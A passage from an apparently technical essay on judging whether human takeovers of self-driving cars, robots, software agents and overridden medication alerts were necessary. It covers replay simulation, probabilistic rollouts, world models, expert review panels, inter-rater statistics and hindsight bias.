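A short simulation can also miss a collision. In the pure replay of the braking example, the gap after three seconds is still 1.5 meters, so a simulation that stopped there would show no contact. Schwall and colleagues also leave out any impacts after the first. They justify this with police data from comparable roads, in which 99 percent of collisions between vehicles, and 95 percent of fatal ones, had no later impact more severe than the first.

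Using a newer software version causes a different problem, because the replay starts from the car's position and speed under the old version when the driver took over. The new version might have slowed down earlier or chosen another lane, and never got into that position. A good result still shows that the new version can recover from there, but a bad one may not mean much. To compare versions, Waymo also runs each candidate release through a fixed set of scenarios, as *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains.

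### Who can check a replay

To check a simulator against reality, Applied Intuition recommends running it on stretches of road where nobody took over and confirming that the simulated car stays close to the real one. If the simulated car drifts away there, the simulator is unreliable. A close match shows that the simulator works while the recording still fits what the simulated car is doing, but it is much weaker evidence about the seconds after a takeover.

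A full check is possible only in a world that is simulated from the start. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) ran each scene twice with different actions by the car and used the second run as the correct answer. That answer is exact, but only for a world where the other vehicles follow a script.

Waymo's later figures rely less on replays. In 2023 it released data on its first million miles with nobody at the wheel, and all 20 contacts happened on the road, not in simulation. With no operator to override the software, there were no overrides to replay. In *Interpreting Safety Outcomes*, Favaro, Victor and colleagues (2023) expect developers to depend on simulation and supervised driving before deployment, and to gain confidence from road data afterwards.

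Waymo still uses replays when deciding whether to release new software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria for that decision. One is a predicted collision rate that combines real collisions with counterfactually simulated ones and near-collisions. The paper doesn't include the targets, and the reviewers it describes, from the owners of each method up to a safety board, are all internal to Waymo.

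Waymo has also developed new models of human drivers. NIEON (Waymo, 2022) represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. ReD, a newer model developed with TU Delft (Waymo, 2026), represents a careful and competent driver. Waymo uses these models as benchmarks, to see whether its software avoids crashes as well as such drivers would. That is a sensible standard for the software, but a model of a careful driver would be too optimistic for predicting what the driver behind will do, because it would brake in time more often than real drivers do.

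Schwall and colleagues invite other researchers to review the events, but an outsider can't rerun a replay because their models of other road users are proprietary, and their diagrams cover only the most serious events and aren't to scale. Waymo controls the software, the recording, the model of the other drivers and the length of the simulation. In the Mountain View case, its replay favored the software over the test driver. This doesn't mean that Waymo adjusted the result, and the company also disclosed 29 simulated contacts that outsiders couldn't have discovered. But when a small change in one assumption reverses a label, even an honest analyst may settle on the assumption that suits the company. Waymo could make its labels easier to check by publishing the assumed reaction time, the assumed braking and the remaining margin for each overlap that its models cleared.

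## Estimating probabilities from many simulated continuations

In the braking example, a difference of an eighth of a second in the follower's reaction time changes the label. A replay with one fixed response, like Waymo's, gives a definite yes or no that can be wrong in either direction, depending on whether the simulated driver reacts faster or slower than the real one.

Rollouts replace the single follower with a range of followers. The follower has 52.5 meters available and needs 28.1 of them for braking, so contact occurs if the reaction takes longer than

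$$\frac{52.5 - 28.1}{15} \approx 1.6 \text{ seconds}.$$

Suppose that 40 percent of drivers react in 1.0 seconds, 40 percent in 1.5 seconds and 20 percent in 2.0 seconds. Only the slowest group makes contact, so the probability of contact is 0.2. Those drivers hit the simulated car after about 3.8 seconds, while both cars are still moving, at a relative speed of about 4.2 m/s (9.5 miles an hour).

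The label for this override is then "necessary with probability 0.2". Reviewers can convert it to a yes or no, but they lose information. On average, one in five such overrides is necessary, and a cut-off at 0.5 would label all five unnecessary.

This probability can differ from the $p$ used to judge whether an override was justified, because a simulation starts from the full recording, which may include a motorcyclist the driver had not seen. To estimate what the driver had reason to fear, reviewers would also have to vary the things the driver didn't know.

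### What more runs can and can't fix

With three reaction times, anyone can work out the probability by hand. Realistic simulations vary many things at once, so analysts draw the assumptions at random, run the simulation $N$ times and count the share of runs that end in contact. If the true probability under the model is $p$, that share has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For $p = 0.2$, the standard error is 0.04 with 100 runs and 0.004 with 10,000. Estimating the probability of a rare harm takes far more runs. If $p$ is 0.001, 1,000 runs have a 37 percent chance of producing no contact.

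The formula only describes the error from drawing a limited number of runs, so adding runs lowers the standard error without correcting mistakes in the model. Every follower in the example brakes at 4 m/s². If real drivers brake at 3.5 m/s², they need 32.1 meters to brake instead of 28.1, and those who react in 1.5 seconds also hit the car. The true probability is then 0.6, but 10,000 runs of the original model would still give 0.2, with a standard error of 0.004.

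### Fractional collisions

*Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete method of this kind from Nuro, a self-driving company. The method first sorts a simulated conflict between two road users into one of 32 types. It then identifies the initiator, whose surprising behavior starts the conflict, and the responder, who has to react. These roles don't imply blame. In the braking example, the simulated Waymo is the initiator and the car behind is the responder.

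The next step is to find the point of reaction, the earliest moment at which the responder could have recognized the conflict. Software proposes this moment and people check it. Reaction time starts at that moment, so the choice affects the estimated probability. If the follower in the braking example could have seen the pedestrian half a second before the Waymo braked, even the slowest drivers would brake within 1.5 seconds of the Waymo, and the probability of contact would fall from 0.2 to zero.

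The method simulates many possible responses from the point of reaction. It mainly varies the reaction time, but also how quickly the braking builds up and how hard it gets. The distributions of these values differ by type of conflict and road user. They describe unimpaired people who are looking at the conflict, and Nuro models inattentive people separately.

A crash model then estimates how much each collision would change the vehicles' speeds. A change of less than 6 miles an hour counts as property damage, 6 to 20 as an injury, and more than 20 as a more serious injury. For pedestrians and cyclists, the thresholds are contact speeds of 5 and 15 miles an hour.

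Finally, the method adds up the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In one example, a cyclist rides out in front of a car, with a 20 percent chance of injury, a 30 percent chance of property damage and a 50 percent chance of no collision, so the event counts as half a collision. In the braking example, each car's speed would change by about 2.1 m/s if the cars weigh the same and don't bounce apart. This is below 5 miles an hour, so the event counts as 0.2 of a property-damage collision.

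Roy-Singh and colleagues selected 316 real collisions and near-collisions to test the method. Some came from SHRP2, a collection of recordings from volunteers' cars, and the rest from dashboard cameras supplied by the company Nexar. The researchers reconstructed the scenes, simulated a range of responses and compared the totals with what had really happened. They also ran a control in which the responder never brakes. The published totals cover 250 scenes:

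| Scenes | Actual collisions | Fractional collisions | Collisions if nobody brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRP2, 17 collisions | 17 | 12.6 | 17 |
| SHRP2, 65 near-collisions | 0 | 4.6 | 17 |
| **SHRP2, all 82** | **17** | **17.15** | **34** |
| Nexar, 131 collisions | 131 | 72.3 | 131 |
| Nexar, 37 near-collisions | 0 | 6.4 | 10 |
| **Nexar, all 168** | **131** | **78.7** | **141** |

The 1 percent error reported in the abstract applies only to the SHRP2 scenes. For the Nexar scenes, the method predicted 40 percent fewer collisions than actually occurred. The researchers attribute this partly to the high proportion of collisions in the Nexar scenes. Each actual collision counts as one, but its predicted score is usually lower because a different driver in the same situation might have avoided it.

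The match with SHRP2 also depends on the mix of scenes. The sample had fewer than four near-collisions for every collision, while the SHRP2 data it came from had fifteen. If the sampled scenes are typical, the method would predict about 1.8 collisions for each real one at the fifteen-to-one ratio.

### Why an accurate total doesn't validate single labels

In the SHRP2 test, the method predicted 4.4 too few collisions in the scenes that ended in a collision and 4.6 too many in those that didn't, so the errors nearly canceled out in the total. Giving all 82 scenes the same score of 0.207 would have made the total exactly right, but reviewers couldn't have used those scores to tell which scenes were dangerous.

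The breakdown by severity is less accurate than the total. The method predicted 2.1 collisions in the most serious class, although none occurred, and 3.2 property-damage collisions when there were seven.

The most probable outcome matched the real one in 91 percent of SHRP2 scenes. That is better than chance, but always guessing "no collision" would have been right in 79 percent. In the Nexar scenes the figure was 51 percent. A mismatch doesn't prove that a probability was wrong, because an event with a probability of 0.2 should happen one time in five. Checking the probabilities requires a large group of events with similar probabilities and known outcomes, but after an override no one can observe what would have happened without it.

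Nuro also re-simulated 250,000 miles recorded by its test vehicles, using a chosen software release. The software initiated six conflicts that had some probability of a collision. Together, these amounted to an expected 0.4 injury collisions and 1.7 property-damage collisions, or about one collision every 120,000 miles. In one of the six, the simulated car turned right into traffic and then stopped for no reason, which gave an 8.5 percent chance of an injury.

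These scores are probably too high, because the other driver follows the recording between the point of reaction and the simulated response, and may accelerate toward the simulated car. Roy-Singh and colleagues accept this because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a fault. They also report six conflicts with cyclists in which the model overestimated injuries because the simulated cyclist couldn't swerve. Both choices suit a search for software faults, but they would make too many overrides look necessary.

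The same runs contained 376 conflicts that other road users initiated. In 13 of them, the modeled human drivers had a better expected outcome than the software. In a separate test on 205 reconstructed scenes, the software had 26 collisions, which is 75 percent fewer than the 103 in the original scenes and 62 percent fewer than the modeled drivers' 68.4.

### Could any policy have avoided the failure?

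When a simulated continuation ends in a crash, engineers also want to know whether different software could have avoided it. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) tested this on a simple driving program at simulated intersections in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*. They rewound each crash by two seconds to allow for reaction time, then tried up to 100 other settings of the program's three adjustable parameters. If none avoided the crash, they handed the car to a separately trained policy that always chose the action with the lowest estimated risk. The other vehicles could react throughout.

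The experiments produced 511 crashes. Other settings avoided 241 of them, the separate policy avoided another 136, and 134 remained. Finding an escape proves that a simulated crash was avoidable, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it was unavoidable, because a better policy might have found a way out, as might the same policy with three seconds instead of two. The cars had a top speed of 2 m/s, so the proportions don't carry over to real traffic.

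An override can be necessary even if the failure was avoidable in this sense. If the car would have crashed under its current software, the driver prevented a crash, even if better software might have avoided it. The test is more useful for judging the timing of an override, because it can show how long the driver could have waited.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of success from different points in simulated robot arm tasks. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps, then ran several continuations from each saved point with small random disturbances to the arm's movements. They counted a point as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 0.5, which required at least three successes in four continuations. They ran up to 16 continuations at points close to the threshold.

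For one policy, 14 of 66 failures had at least one point from which the robot could recover by simply carrying on. Also allowing a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, may release the object and pulls back, raised the number to 34. With a deliberately weakened version of the same policy, the script made things worse, lowering the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51. Whether a failure was avoidable therefore depends on which alternative the reviewer tries.

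The random disturbances also mattered. Without them, the policy failed again in all 61 cases that the researchers could replay exactly, even though in some of these cases a slight nudge was often enough for it to succeed. The researchers chose the size of the disturbances without calibrating it on real robots, so the resulting probabilities depend on that choice.

Increasing the number of continuations to 32 changed the verdict at only 9 of 560 points when the robot carried on. The deadline had a much larger effect. For a second policy, giving the robot a fresh time allowance at each restart changed the result for 29 of 55 failures.

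### World models

Researchers don't always have a good simulator for a robot that folds cloth or wipes a table, but they can train a *world model*, a neural network that generates the camera images likely to follow an action. The policy chooses an action based on the generated image, the world model generates the next image, and these steps repeat until the task succeeds or fails. To label an override, a reviewer could run the policy in the world model many times, starting from the images at takeover.

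The usual test of a world model compares policies' success rates in the model with their success rates in reality. Across 12 combinations of policy and task, *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other world models. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 across six policies. *Physical Canvas* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.885 with added training on the state of the scene, up from 0.602 without it.

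A world model's predicted success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be biased toward success. The line fitted to *ProWorld*'s results implies that a policy that always fails in reality would appear to succeed about 10 percent of the time. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes the same problem in a baseline model, which showed tasks as completed after failed grasps. Better training reduced the average error in success rates, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. A reviewer who relied on a model with this bias would label some necessary overrides unnecessary.

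Some of these tests are also easier than labeling an override. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model received the policy's whole sequence of actions. No such sequence exists after an override, so the policy has to choose its actions from generated images. One wrong image can lead to a wrong action and then more wrong images. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that small errors build up this way over long runs, even in models that generate convincing short videos.

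In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) let policies act on generated images and got much weaker results. They compared seven world models with a conventional simulator. The best model's success rates correlated with the simulator's at 0.597, compared with 0.942 for a second set of simulator runs. The same model was almost useless for predicting the stage of the task at which different policies fail, with a correlation of 0.052.

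The researchers also looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy start to fail. In 95.2 percent of comparisons, the world models understated the change in success rate. In one task, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced the actual success rate in the simulator from 100 percent to zero, but four of the seven models predicted an improvement. This weakness is especially serious for labeling overrides, since people often take over just as a task starts to go wrong.

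### Value functions

A *value function* estimates how well a task is going from the current state, without simulating what follows. In *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025), the value is the probability of reaching the goal before a failure:

$$V(s) = \Pr(\text{goal before failure} \mid s).$$

If failure is the harm in question, $1 - V(s)$ at the moment of takeover estimates the probability that the override was necessary. This holds only if the value function predicts how the same policy would perform alone. If its training data include runs that a person rescued, it may overestimate the policy's chance of succeeding alone because it predicts success with help.

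Leaving human experience out of training can also make the estimates too high. *ROVE* (2026) examines a run in which a value function trained without it assigned too high a value to a state where the robot had only half erased a whiteboard. Training on human examples, including recoveries from such states, corrected the error in that run.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested models of this kind on 35 tasks, including runs in which the robot ignores a mistake, corrects it, or tries to correct it and fails. Models that tracked normal progress well could still respond poorly when the task went backward, and even strong ones had difficulty recognizing a successful recovery. A reviewer of overrides needs to recognize both setbacks and recoveries to judge whether the robot was in trouble and whether the human helped.

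A low value at one moment isn't strong evidence that a takeover was needed. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *UniIntervene* that values often dip briefly while a robot makes contact with an object or adjusts its grip. Their system therefore steps in only when the value has stopped rising, or has fallen, over several steps. With this rule and an automatic recovery policy, human control fell from 34.3 to 14.6 percent of training steps, and the average success rate rose from 81 to 88 percent. These results support using the trend in value, but they don't show which interventions were necessary.

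The policy's own confidence is a poor substitute for a value function. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) gives the example of a robot moving with an empty gripper. The policy may be very unsure whether to open or close it, but the choice has no effect on the task.

Value functions can also score what the human did after taking over, and by this measure 30.1 percent of the takeover segments in *Q-OIL* made negative progress.

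### Re-running software agents

Software agents should be easier to re-run than cars or robots, because a computer can save and restore their files and messages. For example, a reviewer could restore the project and conversation as they were when the README update was interrupted, let the agent continue twenty times, and count how often it damaged something.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this method in a simulated back office where agents issued refunds and corrected stock records. A supervising AI model could replace an agent's action before it took effect. The researchers then restored the state just before that action and ran five continuations with the replacement and five with the original action. The difference in success rates estimates the benefit of the override.

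The comparison with the original action is essential because an agent that failed once may succeed on another try. When the researchers restarted failed runs at a random step and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded. They had already excluded 40 of the 143 runs because the outcome changed too often on restart. For those runs, a verdict based on one continuation would have depended heavily on luck.

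Several AI models reviewed one failed run and proposed sending a different email. With that email, the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five with its original email. Another model proposed changing a refund at the step before, which reduced the agent's successes from three in five to none. But with only five runs, a success rate of one in five has a standard error of about 0.18, so small differences between interventions may be due to chance.

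Errors in restoring an agent's state can be hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. The restored runs differed from the original for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and for 20 when they failed 20 percent of the time. The saved state didn't include the position of the random number generator. When the researchers restored that too, all 24 runs matched the original. Copies of the same saved state had agreed with one another even before this fix, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

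An exact match helps reviewers check that a restored state is complete. To estimate a probability, they want new random draws from the right distribution.

Reconstructed states can also differ in ways that checks miss. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed agent runs. Under the declared settings, 42 runs passed all their checks. Resetting the random seed before every step raised this to 68. In one run that passed both ways, a login token worked in one reconstruction but not in the other. An agent continuing from those two states could have had different results.

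There is little evidence on human interruptions of software agents. The supervisors in *ReplayRCA* were AI models, and the other two experiments re-executed fixed instructions without a model choosing new actions. Baumann and colleagues recorded real interruptions, but a conversation log alone can't restore the programmer's files, installed software and accounts. Reviewers would need a snapshot of these from the moment of the interruption and access to the same version of the agent.

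## Review by expert panels

An expert panel can judge an override from the record even when nobody can restore the system and let it continue without the override. A panel can also consider whether the override was justified given what the human knew, which no simulation can settle. To decide whether the override was necessary, panel members rely on a replay or on their own idea of what the system would have done, and either may be wrong.

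### Showing the record in stages

The results depend heavily on which overrides the panel sees. If a company submits only those that ended in a crash or a complaint, the panel will see an unusually bad set and know it. Random selection avoids this. Analysts can add cases from rare groups, such as simulated contacts, if they later weight each group by its real size. They should also include some moments when nobody took over, to catch missed overrides.

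Someone without a vote then prepares the files and cuts each record at the moment of override. The members work separately and follow the written labeling rule. For the Mountain View crash, they could see the record in three stages:

1. The recording up to the takeover, as close as possible to the driver's view, with the driver's reason for taking over. Each member estimates the probability of harm if the car carries on, and decides whether the takeover was justified.
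2. The next second or two, ending before the impact. Members judge the timing, and whether the driver should have checked the lane before steering into it.
3. The outcome and the replay, including the replay's assumptions. Members decide whether the override was necessary.

Members submit each answer before the next stage opens. If they later change an answer, the analysts should keep both versions and the reason. Some changes correct an oversight, such as when a member notices on a second viewing that the motorcycle was already visible in a mirror when the driver took over. But a member who decides the takeover was unjustified because the replay ended harmlessly is using information the driver didn't have.

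Panel members discuss their disagreements only after everyone has voted. If they still disagree, another reviewer decides or the label stays "undetermined". Analysts should measure agreement on the first votes, since people who have talked a case through agree more often whether or not they are right.

### Doctors and medication alerts

Hospital researchers have the most practice with this kind of review. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software may warn about an allergy, a dangerous interaction with another drug, or a dose that the patient's kidneys can't handle. The doctor can change the order or dismiss the warning, and researchers call a dismissal an override.

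These systems advise doctors but don't prescribe or give drugs on their own, so the doctor is rejecting a recommendation, and the counterfactual is what would have happened if the doctor had followed it. The typical mistake also differs, because a safety driver who takes over needlessly has been too careful, whereas a doctor who wrongly dismisses an alert hasn't been careful enough. The panel methods can also be used for cars and robots, but the percentages don't apply to them.

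*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of doctors overriding such alerts. Typically, a group of physicians, pharmacists and nurses drew up criteria for each type of alert from guidelines and clinical experience, and reviewers then applied them to patients' charts. They judged an override appropriate if the doctor had an acceptable reason, such as that the patient had already tolerated the drug. "Appropriate" is therefore close to "justified" and doesn't depend on whether the patient was harmed.

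The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent. Much of this variation comes from the type of alert. In one inpatient study, a physician and a pharmacist approved 98 percent of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts but 62 percent of overrides of drug-interaction alerts.

In two studies of intensive care at one hospital, reviewers judged 27 percent of overrides of kidney-function alerts appropriate in 2009–2011 and 87.5 percent in 2016–2017. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that doctors had become better at judging alerts, because the hospital had meanwhile replaced its own carefully tuned software with a commercial product that also warned about routine potassium and magnesium orders, and doctors were usually right to dismiss those warnings. In the later study, two clinical pharmacists independently reviewed 2,448 overrides of five types of alert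 and judged 81.6 percent appropriate. They accepted an override if, for instance, the patient had been taking the drug at home without a recorded reaction.

A panel's findings depend as much on which overrides it reviews as on the criteria it uses. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) took eight overrides from each of the 62 primary care prescribers who dismissed drug interaction alerts most often. Reviewers judged 68.2 percent of the 496 overrides appropriate, but that rate applies to frequent overriders and may be too low for other prescribers. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014), which studied alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys, also drew 200 of its 300 overrides from the most frequent overriders. Its reviewers knew that they might be judging frequent overriders' decisions, but not how often any individual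 overrode alerts. They judged fewer than a third of the overrides appropriate.

A panel can also judge separately whether the advice was correct and whether it was relevant to the case. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) had pairs of pharmacists judge 647 alerts at a German university hospital, most of which the software had rated severe. The pharmacists first asked whether the alert was medically correct, then whether it mattered for this patient. A warning that two drugs together can raise potassium is correct, but it was not relevant if the patient's potassium was normal. They judged 535 alerts correct and only 105 of those relevant, or 16 percent of the total. A doctor could have dismissed the other 542 with good reason. The same two steps would suit a robot that stops because a person is nearby, since the person may be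 there but in no danger.

Reviewers can also learn from alerts that doctors follow. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022) examined 200 overridden and 182 accepted alerts from an emergency department and found only 7.3 percent of them clinically relevant. A doctor who changes a good order because of an irrelevant alert should have overridden the alert. The 7.3 percent isn't typical of all alerts, because the researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often dismissed.

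Criteria that rely on the doctor's stated reason are also weak because doctors may not choose that reason carefully. At the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital, prescribers overrode 98.9 percent of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023, according to Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Physicians there told the researchers that they expect these alerts and often pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option. Reviewers can sometimes check a reason against other records. In 70 percent of the alerts, the patient had received the drug before, and in 52 percent they had received it after the allergy was on file. Such records are better evidence than a reason picked from a menu, although a patient who received a drug may still have reacted to it.

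### Sorting drivers' interventions

Two recent studies of driving sorted interventions by cause but did not determine whether they were necessary. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, studied cars that trainees drove through Las Vegas from a remote station, so the safety driver was overriding another human rather than an autonomous system. The safety driver sat in the car and took over if the trainee broke a traffic rule, departed from an announced maneuver or created a possible danger.

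The researchers used video to classify 183 interventions from about 14,300 kilometers of driving with 25 trainees. In 38 percent, the trainee was impatient with other road users or obstacles, or reacted to them too late. In 22 percent, the car was leaving its lane, in 19 percent the trainee braked too late for a sign or signal, and in 8 percent a traffic light was turning red. The rest had other causes.

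These categories helped the researchers decide what to train. They can't show how often safety drivers were right to intervene, because the researchers kept only interventions in which the safety driver appropriately took over after a trainee's mistake. Hans and Adamy add that they don't know whether those mistakes would have led to danger. They also don't report how often two people classifying the same video would have agreed, which a second, independent reviewer would have let them measure with little extra work.

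Reviewers of California's disengagement reports have only a few words per report to work from. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, examined 14,778 reports from 2022 and 2023. Companies reused their wording so much that the 8,216 reports for 2022 contained only 238 different descriptions. The researchers read each description and assigned a cause. The most common was a wrong prediction of what another road user would do, which accounted for 24 percent of the reports with a known cause.

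Human drivers initiated about 86 percent of the disengagements, some purely as a precaution. A panel can't determine whether such a takeover was necessary from its cause or from a stock phrase.

Khan and colleagues also gave a language model, Google's Gemini Pro, examples from 2022 and asked it to classify the reports from 2023. It matched the researchers' category for 95 percent of the reports but only 78 percent of the distinct descriptions. The first figure is higher because the model did well on a few phrases that occurred many times, so the second is the better guide to how it would handle new wording. Both figures measure agreement with the researchers' reading, which may be wrong.

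### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who label nearly everything "unnecessary" will agree most of the time even if they never agree on which overrides were necessary. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed share of cases on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

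Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers label 100 overrides as follows:

| | B: necessary | B: unnecessary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: necessary** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **A: unnecessary** | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| **Total** | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Suppose two reviewers each judge 6 of 100 overrides necessary and 94 unnecessary, and they agree on 92, so $p_o = 0.92$. By chance they would both say "necessary" in $0.06 \times 0.06$ of cases and both say "unnecessary" in $0.94 \times 0.94$, which gives $p_e = 0.887$. Kappa is therefore $0.033/0.113$, or about 0.29. If they had instead agreed on 46 necessary and 46 unnecessary overrides and disagreed on the other eight, four in each direction, the raw agreement would still be 92 percent, but kappa would be 0.84.

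The low value reflects a real problem, because B agrees only two times in six when A says "necessary", and those cases matter most to an engineer deciding what to fix. HealthExec's *JAMIA: High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success* reports a similar gap in a test of a framework for judging medication alerts. The reviewers agreed on 85 percent of 487 alerts, but their reliability was only moderate.

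Kappa also depends on how common necessary overrides are, even if the reviewers' skill stays the same. Suppose each reviewer recognizes 80 percent of necessary overrides and 97 percent of unnecessary ones, and that their errors are independent:

| Overrides that are truly necessary | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 0.61 |
| 5% | 93% | 0.44 |
| 1% | 94% | 0.16 |

As necessary overrides become rarer, raw agreement between reviewers rises and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, falls. When 1 percent of overrides are necessary, only about a fifth of those that a reviewer labels necessary actually are. A company can raise its kappa just by giving the panel a more balanced sample, so it should also publish the full table of votes.

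Eleven of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review reported a kappa, with values from 0.79 to 0.97. Some of these high values need checking. The later intensive-care study reported 92.1 percent raw agreement and a kappa of 0.89. With two labels, that much agreement can't give a kappa above about 0.84, and if 81.6 percent of overrides were appropriate, kappa should be about 0.74. The reported kappa therefore can't measure agreement on a simple choice between appropriate and inappropriate, though the pharmacists may have used more than two labels.

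High agreement is also to be expected when reviewers follow the same detailed criteria. If the criteria include "will monitor" as an acceptable reason, two careful pharmacists will both accept it, even when nobody went on to monitor the patient.

### Estimating each reviewer's errors

Kappa measures how often reviewers agree but doesn't show which reviewers are wrong. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each reviewer's errors when nobody knows the right answers. In their example, five anesthetists rated whether 45 patients were fit for an anesthetic.

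The model estimates the share of overrides that were truly necessary and, for each reviewer, a sensitivity (the share of necessary overrides they label necessary) and a specificity (the share of unnecessary overrides they label unnecessary). The calculation starts by treating the majority vote as the truth and counting how often each reviewer departs from it. It uses those error rates to estimate the probability that each override was necessary, giving more weight to reviewers who seem more accurate. It then re-estimates the error rates from these probabilities and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

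Suppose the estimates settle at 10 percent necessary overrides. Reviewers A and B each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8, while C has 0.9 and 0.98. If A and B say "necessary" and C says "unnecessary", the odds that the override was necessary are

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.6}{0.2} \times \frac{0.6}{0.2} \times \frac{0.1}{0.98} \approx 0.10,$$

which is a probability of about 9 percent. If the votes are the other way round, with only C saying "necessary", the probability is about 56 percent. C outvotes the other two both times.

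Estimating reviewers' accuracy without knowing the correct answers normally takes at least three reviewers. Two reviewers can produce four combinations of votes, whose shares must add up to one, so the data provide three independent numbers for five unknowns: each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, and the share of overrides that were necessary. Three reviewers provide seven numbers for seven unknowns. Analysts must also assume that most reviewers do better than guessing, because otherwise the data fit just as well with every label reversed. If the sample contains only five necessary overrides, analysts cannot estimate any reviewer's sensitivity with much precision.

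The model's main assumption is that reviewers make their errors independently. Suppose ten of 100 overrides were necessary, but in five of those ten a parked van hid a cyclist from every camera. Three reviewers watch the recordings, miss the same five cyclists and get everything else right. Because they agree on all 100 overrides, the model's estimates are that 5 percent were necessary and that each reviewer has a sensitivity of 100 percent. The true figures are 10 and 50 percent. Adding a fourth reviewer or a thousand more overrides of the same kind would only make the wrong estimates look more certain.

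Reviewers can make the same error because they saw the same replay, had the same training or relied on the same summary. In the study of kidney-damaging drugs, a researcher picked out the relevant facts from each chart before a physician reviewed the case. If the researcher overlooked a test result, the physician may never have seen it. A panel can reduce this risk by having some reviewers work from the raw record or by including people with different expertise, though neither step would have revealed the hidden cyclists.

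### Knowing how it ended

Reviewers who know the outcome of an event may all overestimate how likely it was beforehand, an error called *hindsight bias*. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with, among other cases, an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Participants estimated the probability of four possible endings. Those who didn't know the ending gave a British victory 34 percent on average, while those he told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory was 21 percent among people who didn't know the ending and 38 percent among those he told that the Gurkhas had won.

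In a second experiment, he asked people who had read an ending to answer as if they had not. They still gave that ending too high a probability. Telling a panel to ignore the crash is therefore unlikely to be enough.

For overrides, hindsight bias distorts the estimate of $p$, the probability of harm as it looked to the driver. Reviewers tend to overestimate how obvious the danger was after seeing a simulated collision, and to underestimate it after seeing a harmless replay. With the costs used earlier, overriding is worthwhile when $p$ is above 0.005, so even a small shift in the estimate can reverse the verdict on a cautious driver.

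*Outcome bias* affects the verdict even when everyone knows the probability. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in 1988 in five experiments with students. In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a heart patient's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8 percent of patients. Students rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded than when the patient died, although they already knew the risk and the death gave them no reason to think the decision worse. Students whom the researchers asked about this said that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings, but their ratings still depended on the outcome.

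Experts also judge the same care more harshly when the outcome is worse. In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues took 21 cases in which a patient was harmed under anesthesia and wrote a second version of each, with identical care but a temporary injury made permanent or the reverse. They divided the versions among 112 practicing anesthesiologists, who didn't know the purpose of the study. When the injury changed from temporary to permanent, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. When it changed from permanent to temporary, the share rose by 28 points. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 cases.

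A swing of about 30 points is larger than many differences a company would want to measure, such as the difference between two groups of safety drivers. Blinding reviewers to the severity of the outcome should remove the swing. But all of Caplan's reviewers knew that the patient had been injured, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have judged the same care if the file had left out the outcome.

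Blinding reviewers to the outcome works only if they can't guess it. If a panel meets only after crashes, its members know that a crash followed, even if the recording stops at the takeover. The takeover also suggests that someone saw a danger. One remedy is to mix in recordings of uneventful overrides and of moments when nobody intervened, all cut in the same way. Blinding probably won't work on reviewers from the industry for a well-known event like the Mountain View crash.

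In the later intensive-care study, the people who judged whether a patient had come to harm didn't know whether the override had been appropriate, so this couldn't bias their verdict. To keep knowledge of the outcome from biasing the verdict on the override itself, the pharmacists would have needed charts that stopped when the doctor dismissed the alert.

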